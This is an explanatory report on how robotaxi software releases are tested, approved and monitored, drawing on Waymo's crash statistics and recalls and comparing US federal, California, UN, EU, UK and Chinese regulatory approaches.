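If the known fault causes one dangerous event a week, the company should expect two events during two more weeks of testing. If that testing has a 5% chance of catching a new fault that would cause 20 events, it prevents only one event on average, so the company should release the repair. But if the company first restricts where the cars drive and so prevents nine in ten of the known fault's events, it should expect only 0.2 events in the same two weeks, and it should keep testing. A restriction therefore reduces the immediate danger and gives engineers time to check the repair properly.

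An urgent repair still needs the full set of regression tests after it is approved. Engineers may have tested it only on the scenes that prompted it, and later releases will build on the same code.

### An example: adding freeways

The operator of the imaginary city taxi now wants to allow freeways with speed limits of up to 65 mph. Engineers begin by listing the new situations. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes combining each condition in the ODD with each of 21 driving behaviours. Each combination yields a family of test scenarios with its own pass criteria. With three levels of light and three kinds of weather, one new road type adds 189 combinations. Some make no sense on a freeway, such as turning left at traffic lights. The list can also miss situations that depend on other people's unusual behaviour, such as a police traffic break.

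Higher speed alone invalidates much of the older evidence. The taxi needs about 60 metres to stop from 45 mph, but 120 metres from 65 mph. Tests which showed that it reliably detects obstacles 60 metres away are no longer sufficient. The reviewer might sort the evidence like this:

| Evidence from city streets | Does it carry over to freeways? |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, computer hardware | Mostly, after checks for long drives at high speed |
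| Detection of vehicles and people | Only at the tested distances and speeds |
| Yielding at crossings and junctions | Hardly, but the car must still detect workers and stranded motorists |
| Response to cones and closed lanes | Not without new tests, since closures have different layouts and leave less time |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | No, because stopping in a freeway lane can cause a severe crash |
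| Remote assistance | Staff and procedures do, but the car may have nowhere safe to wait |
| Crash record | No, because it measures a different kind of driving |
| Field monitoring | The organisation does, but its automatic triggers need new settings |

If engineers retrain the software for freeways, they also have to repeat the regression tests for the city, where most passengers will still be.

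The reviewer could first approve one freeway, in daylight and dry weather, for 100,000 miles, and suspend the approval after a single entry into a closed lane. A clean record over that distance would rule out only faults that occur more than once in about 33,000 miles, so the reviewer should widen the limits slowly. Rain, darkness and additional freeways would each need their own evidence. The approval should also lapse with each new software release until engineers have rechecked it, because Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again months after a repair that had seemed to work.

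### A safety case that continues in service

Reviewers who approve a release are predicting that it will be safe enough, and the company can check that prediction against the fleet's first months of driving. Suppose reviewers expected 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, or 7 in the first 10 million miles, but the fleet had 12. If the prediction were right, the probability of 12 or more crashes would be about 5%. The company should then look for a fault in the release and also in the prediction method, because it probably used the same method to approve other releases.

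ISO 26262 defines a safety case in terms of evidence from development. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes a longer cycle at Waymo, in which data from service continue to raise or lower confidence after approval. UL 4600 requires this. Koopman and Widen explain that it accepts considerable uncertainty at the first release and requires developers to manage it with safety performance indicators and feedback from the field. The standard also counts more kinds of loss than ISO 26262, including property damage, but it lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, so they can set a lenient limit.

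ISO/TS 5083, a specification for the safety of automated driving systems, builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to Nouri and colleagues, safety specialists wanted it to account for rapid cycles of development, monitoring and updates. A draft suggested that Level 3 cars need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. Betschinske and colleagues point out that calculating the test distance from an acceptance criterion, as in the emergency braking example, would give an impractically high figure. A developer who follows the draft therefore needs other evidence about the rarest dangers, and some of it can be gathered only once the cars are in service.

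### Does a good average excuse a repeated failure?

Waymo has the strongest statistical evidence of safety of any driverless service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They had about 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

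The comparison is careful in several ways. It counts every injury crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of fault, and includes injuries to people outside the car. The human benchmark comes from police records for the same counties, and Waymo adjusted it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raised the benchmark because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

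IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, also found 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. Researchers at the institute, which US insurers fund, excluded duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. The rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. The researchers had to rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and could not calculate rates for other companies.

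Koopman and Widen argue that a low average crash rate is necessary but not sufficient. In one of their hypothetical examples, automated cars halve the number of deaths, but every person they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept this, and the law wouldn't excuse it either. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone is still guilty, even after 40 years of careful driving. US recalls are similar, because regulators usually look for a specific dangerous behaviour rather than a high overall crash rate.

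Waymo's data are reassuring so far about the concern that risk could be concentrated on one group. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and also did much better than expected with cyclists and motorcyclists. But the published categories don't separate out road workers or children near school buses, the groups that the recent recalls concern.

They also object that new cars have better safety equipment than the average car, which could hide poor driving by the software. Waymo partly answers this by citing a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

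But the average conceals specific faults. A fault that injured someone once in 10 million miles would raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.77 injury crashes per million miles and reduce its advantage over human drivers from 82% to 80%. Over 271 million miles, it would add about 27 crashes, roughly as many as chance variation could produce. Yet in a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, the same fault would injure about 20 people a year.

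Waymo pools the results of all its software releases, so the comparison can't show whether the latest release is worse than earlier ones. The comparison also excludes freeways, where the company has too few miles, and doesn't report deaths separately. At the US average that Koopman and Widen cite, one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would have had about four deaths in that distance, too few for a firm comparison. Waymo says the comparison isn't meant to settle whether its cars are safe enough, and refers to its release criteria for that.

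The two sides agree on more than the public argument suggests. Favarò and colleagues call the choice between average outcomes and acceptable behaviour in single events a false one, and Waymo's criteria include both. Koopman thinks that looking only for specific defects is also inadequate. If every robotaxi drove like an average 18-year-old, there might be no single defect to recall, but the roads would be more dangerous than they are now.

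Waymo's reviewers and Koopman disagree about how to judge a release when the results conflict. Waymo's reviewers weigh all the criteria together, so strong results on some may outweigh a weak result on another. Koopman treats each requirement as a separate limit that a release has to meet, so a car that fails to stop for school buses is unacceptable no matter how few people it injures elsewhere.

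The crash comparison shows that Waymo's city service as a whole has caused far fewer injuries than human driving would have. The two rates imply that human drivers covering the same 4 million miles a week would have about 12 more injury crashes. Even if they drove only half as far, because they made no empty trips, they would have about five more. This is a strong reason not to shut the service down over a fault that rarely hurts anyone, but it does not justify leaving a known fault in place when a repair or a narrow restriction could deal with it.

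Koopman and Widen show that specific behaviours need their own limits, but not where to set them. They want negligent driving to be "vanishingly small", which is slow to prove. To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 encounters without a failure. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take nearly two years. A strict limit would therefore have to apply during service as well as at release, with any breach leading at once to a restriction on driving in the conditions where it happened. This would address most of Koopman and Widen's concern while the rest of the service continued to prevent injuries.

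### What qualification must contain

If reviewers expect rare problems to remain, an approval should include at least:

- the exact software, vehicle, ODD and locations it covers, with a maximum mileage
- separate limits for the most serious behaviours, set before the results are in, which a good average can't offset
- an estimate of how often the fleet will discover new dangerous scenarios, with an upper limit
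- a scene-by-scene comparison with the previous release, and an explanation for each serious new failure
- a list of the older evidence that the approval relies on, and of the changes that would invalidate it
- a staged rollout with stopping rules and a tested way to restore the previous version or suspend service
- field monitoring that is already working, with an estimate of the share of failures it misses

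## What regulators require before and after deployment

A company that has met its own release criteria may still need a government's permission to put the car on the road. Systems of regulation differ mainly in who approves the ODD, who must hear about problems, and who can narrow or stop the service:

| System | Who approves the ODD | Who must hear about problems | Who can narrow or stop service |
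|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Nobody | NHTSA | NHTSA, but only by way of a recall |
| California | DMV | DMV and NHTSA | DMV; local emergency officials for a limited area |
| European Union | Vehicle approval authority; member states control road access | Vehicle approval authority | Vehicle approval authority and member states |
| United Kingdom, once its Act is fully in force | Transport secretary | Transport secretary | Transport secretary |

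### Federal law in the United States

No federal agency approves an ADS before a company sells it or uses it to carry passengers. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the federal safety standards, none of which tests how well an ADS drives. If NHTSA suspects a safety defect, it can demand information, open an investigation, and order a recall if the company won't start one. It can also examine whether a recall worked, as it is now doing with Waymo's recall involving school buses.

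A manufacturer must file a recall report within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists. In practice, this period usually starts when the company itself decides that there is a defect. In the school bus case, Waymo made that decision 71 days after the earliest event it listed.

Crash reports reach NHTSA sooner, under an order from 2021 called the Standing General Order. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, notes that the current version eased some of the reporting duties. It took effect in June 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out what the 106 companies named in the order must now report if the ADS was driving at the time of a crash or within the 30 seconds before it:

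- They have five calendar days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag, requires a tow truck, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.
- They have until the 15th of the following month to report other crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved.

The time limit for reporting starts when the company hears of an alleged crash from any source, including a news report, even if it hasn't confirmed the allegation. In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office for a three-year renewal of its authority to collect these crash reports. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

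The order covers only crashes, and many of the problems behind Waymo's recalls caused none. The order doesn't require companies to report a car that passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed freeway lane without hitting anything. Some commenters had proposed adding near misses, but NHTSA refused because of the extra work for companies and pointed out that it also uses complaints and news reports. The school bus investigation did begin with a news report, but these sources depend on somebody filming the event.

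The current reporting workload seems light. NHTSA expects about 5,400 ADS crash reports a year, each taking two hours. With updates, that comes to about 11,000 hours, or the work of six full-time employees across 67 companies. Reporting every near miss could take far more work, since a fleet can brake hard thousands of times a week. Reporting a shorter list of serious events, such as passing an active school bus or entering a closed lane, would add little work.

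Another complaint is that outsiders can't learn much from the published reports. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objects that companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the description of the crash. Outsiders would need these items to connect a crash with a particular software release or an ODD exit. NHTSA replies that federal law protects confidential business information and that it limits what companies can withhold.

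The order also doesn't require mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA regards the reports as an early warning of defects, not as a way to compare companies. If a crash looks suspicious, the agency can request the mileage in an investigation. This is reasonable for a single crash that stands out, but a slow rise in minor crashes is hard to notice without knowing how far the fleet drove.

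A software update needs no federal approval, even when it is the remedy in a recall. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the agency began collecting comments in July 2026 and will continue until July 2027. The topics of the proposed chapters include safety cases, work zones and remote assistance.

### California's permits

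California requires a permit for each phase, from testing with a driver to commercial service. The state revised its rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that a company must drive 50,000 test miles at each phase with ordinary cars, or 500,000 with heavy trucks, and must also submit a safety case.

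California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a permit applicant to describe its cars' operational design domain (ODD), list conditions in which the cars can't drive reliably, and explain what a car does when it encounters one of them. The applicant must also certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside the ODD. The department may consult outside experts about the safety case, and it grants the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk.

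A company with a permit needs the department's approval before it does any of the following:

- changes the SAE level of automation
- adds a type of road or a geographic area
- raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph
- removes a restricted condition, such as snow
- adds a make or model of vehicle
- changes the days or hours of operation

For an ordinary car, the company has to submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles throughout the new ODD.

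Under the older rules, for example, the DMV approved Waymo's amendment of November 21, 2025, which added parts of Northern and Southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego, and a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo then also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services. In January 2026, Waymo asked the commission to accept an updated passenger safety plan. It began opening rides in San Diego in September, ten months after the DMV's decision.

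The ODD in that amendment covers every type of road, every speed limit, all hours, and all rain and fog. The only weather it rules out for driverless cars is widespread snow or ice on the road. It does not exclude floodwater or construction zones. Waymo adds that it may adjust the actual limits for some or all of its cars at any time.

The DMV had therefore approved an outer boundary, and Waymo decided where the cars drove within it. The permit already covered freeways, so Waymo didn't need an amendment to stop using them in May 2026 or to resume in June. A domain this wide also makes the ODD question on the federal crash form less useful, because almost any crash inside the mapped area counts as within the ODD. Commenters asked NHTSA for more detailed ODD categories, but the agency thought they would complicate the form unnecessarily.

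California collects more information than NHTSA does about cars in service:

| What the company reports | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Crashes, with the full text of the federal report | Same as the federal deadline |
| A safety defect | Same day as the federal recall report |
| A police officer's notice of a traffic violation | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent |
| Immobilised cars | Every quarter |
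| Miles driven | Every quarter |

The police notices, which began on July 1, 2026, can alert the DMV to violations even when there is no crash. The quarterly mileage makes it possible to calculate rates per mile, which the federal reports don't allow on their own. But companies have to report hard braking only from test driving, so the routine reports from commercial service don't include it.

The rules also address problems like those in the San Francisco power cut. Since July, staff have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If an emergency official declares an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. That deadline applies only to sending the instruction, so a car waiting in a junction for remote help may take much longer to leave.

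The DMV can now restrict a permit without suspending it, for instance by reducing the fleet, excluding a type of road, or requiring a driver in the car. It can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", the term it used when it barred Waymo from freeways in November. The company can request a hearing within five days, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

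The department may also immediately suspend any cars subject to an open federal recall of their driving system. It evidently hasn't used this power against Waymo's whole fleet, since city service continued while the flood recall had no final remedy. Strict enforcement could discourage companies from reporting a defect before they have a repair, although federal law would still require them to report it.

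Critics of state permits object that rules differ between states, and NHTSA wants federal requirements to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. Waymo describes its technology as "highly transferable to new environments" and says it tests each new area before driving there without anyone at the wheel. If that is right, a separate approval for every extension of the operating domain adds little. But Waymo's problems with floods in Texas and ramp closures in Phoenix suggest that local conditions still matter.

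### The United Nations rules

In most of the world outside North America, an authority or its technical service examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, such as EU members, the United Kingdom and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is similar but covers countries under a separate agreement, including the United States, China and Canada. It binds companies only in countries that have written it into national law. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to the Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

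The method combines several kinds of evidence, known as pillars, because no single test can cover everything a driverless car may meet. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global regulation requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and document a safety case. The manufacturer must then monitor the cars in service and report on them. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that the manufacturer's safety processes are subject to audit and that each vehicle must store data about its automated driving.

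The rules require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at their phones, but harder to measure. The draft guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept.

Much of the detail is unfinished. In March 2027, the forum is due to adopt the guidance on interpreting both regulations, and a working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's agenda includes remote assistance, how to describe an ODD, in-service reporting, and which system updates should count as significant. A British paper for the group found requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment in the text, so two authorities could approve the same car on different evidence.

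Regulators are also considering leading indicators. The European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers. When researchers compared a crash with a stretch of normal driving, they could identify the riskier one from the distance to the vehicle ahead about 88% of the time. This supports collecting data on near misses as well as crashes. Such data wouldn't reveal a car that illegally passes a school bus at a comfortable distance from everything else, so regulators would also need indicators for traffic violations.

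Carmakers' associations welcomed the regulations but object to a proposal to have one authority certify both a company's management systems and its vehicles, which they warn could force companies to obtain two or three approvals of the same system. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, regards the regulations as the start of a developing framework and not as "definitive validation" of the technology.

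### European Union law

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers automated valet parking and driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route between two points. The manufacturer submits its ODD and safety evidence to an approval authority for assessment. After approval, the manufacturer must collect data from the vehicles in service and report safety data to the authorities.

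An operator with an approved vehicle needs separate permission to run a taxi service, because member states regulate traffic and local transport. In Germany, for example, a state authority has to approve the area where the vehicles will operate.

The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is more concrete than the ISO definition, but it doesn't specify whether a vehicle with low average risk is acceptable if it repeatedly fails in the same way. An authority could consider only the overall level of risk, or it could emphasise "situations" and compare the car with human drivers only at stopped school buses.

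The regulation remains in force, and its latest amendment took effect on March 24, 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer can have approved. Robotaxis appear to remain under the old limit. Developers see such limits as an obstacle to mass production, but they also restrict how many people an undiscovered fault can affect.

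### The United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of it isn't yet in force. Under the Act, the transport secretary will authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally in stated locations and circumstances. They must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and if nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

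Once vehicles are in use, the Act lets the government demand information, order a company to correct a problem, impose fines, and change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them rather than assign blame. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold relevant information. That addresses a weakness of in-service monitoring, which is that the company controls most of the data.

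In June 2025, the Department for Transport said it aimed to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. It brought forward a separate permit scheme for pilot passenger services to spring 2026, after developers pressed for an earlier start. Taxi-like services also need the consent of the local licensing authority. The Act leaves reporting deadlines to regulations, which will also have to settle when a software update needs a new decision. Until those regulations apply, nobody can judge how strict the system is in practice.

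### China

China's industry ministry is preparing a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, based on the global regulation but more detailed, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Beijing Daily's *全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports that the draft was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026. The draft adds a uniform set of test scenarios to the UN method. This would make different companies' results comparable, but developers could also tune their software to the scenarios.

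Until the standard applies, companies operate under national and local pilot schemes. The authorities can stop new services quickly, as they did in 2026 when they suspended robotaxi authorisations.

### Does a software update need new approval?

A dangerous change to a driverless car may leave its ODD unchanged, as did the update to Waymo's prediction software that caused the school bus fault. California wouldn't require prior approval for such an update, because software changes need it only if they bring about a change on the state's list. In the EU, the manufacturer gives software relevant to the approval an identification number. An update needs an extension of the approval only if it affects an approved characteristic. The manufacturer makes the first assessment, and it could easily have judged a better prediction method to be harmless. China's written rules are stricter. In 2021, its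 industry ministry prohibited companies from adding or updating automated driving functions over the air without approval.

Approving every update would be slow. California's DMV has 30 business days just to tell an applicant whether an application is complete. If Waymo's school bus repair had waited that long, the fleet would have driven another 12 million miles with the old fault. At one citation per 1.2 million miles, that would mean about ten more violations. Developers therefore have a good argument against prior approval for urgent repairs. The argument is weaker for routine releases, where a few weeks' delay rarely endangers anyone.

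The Netherlands has proposed a different solution for software that uses machine learning. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as a management system through which authorities would check how a company handles its data, testing and model changes, so they wouldn't have to reapprove the model after each update. This would keep repairs fast, but a company can follow a good process and still release a regression. Japan has pointed out that failures in end-to-end systems are harder to reproduce and trace to a cause, which would also make such audits harder.

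A regulator could instead require companies to notify it of every driving-software release and include the scene-by-scene comparison with the previous version. It could then examine a sample of these releases, plus any that introduced serious new failures. Companies could release urgent repairs immediately and send the comparison within days.

### Checking before release or acting afterwards

An outside check before deployment can find a missing emergency procedure or a poorly supported safety claim before anyone is at risk, but it can't find many rare faults. Even completing California's 50,000 test miles without a failure would rule out only problems that occur more often than about once every 17,000 miles. A problem as frequent as the school bus fault would have about a 4% chance of appearing in that distance. The safety case may draw on far more driving and simulation, but the regulator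 then depends on the company's own evidence.

Regulators who act after a defect appears can use evidence from the fleet's driving, but the public is exposed to the defect while that evidence accumulates. About eight weeks passed between the first known school bus event and the end of the update. At two million miles a week, a fault of that frequency would produce about 13 violations in eight weeks. Waymo's fleet now drives twice as far each week, so the same fault would produce about 27 over the same period.

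Developers reply that waiting for approval also leads to deaths and injuries if the cars are safer than human drivers. If a service in a new city drove 200,000 miles a week and matched Waymo's safety record elsewhere, each month of delay would mean one to three additional injury crashes, depending on how many of those miles were driven empty. But this estimate assumes that the cars would be as safe in the new city, which the approval is meant to check.

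Prior approval is most useful for checking things that don't depend on observing rare events. A regulator can hold a drill to see whether staff answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, feed a known failure into the company's monitoring to see whether analysts notice it, and confirm that the company can suspend service within minutes. These checks also speed up later enforcement by making it more likely that someone will detect and report a fault.

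Fleet size connects the two approaches, but California doesn't list it among the changes that need approval. The DMV can reduce a fleet after finding a problem, but a company can grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 without amending its permit, as long as it keeps to the approved roads, areas and vehicles. A rare fault would then appear five times as often across the fleet. If the regulator set a maximum weekly mileage in the permit and raised it as the service record grew, it could limit exposure without knowing in advance which faults remain.
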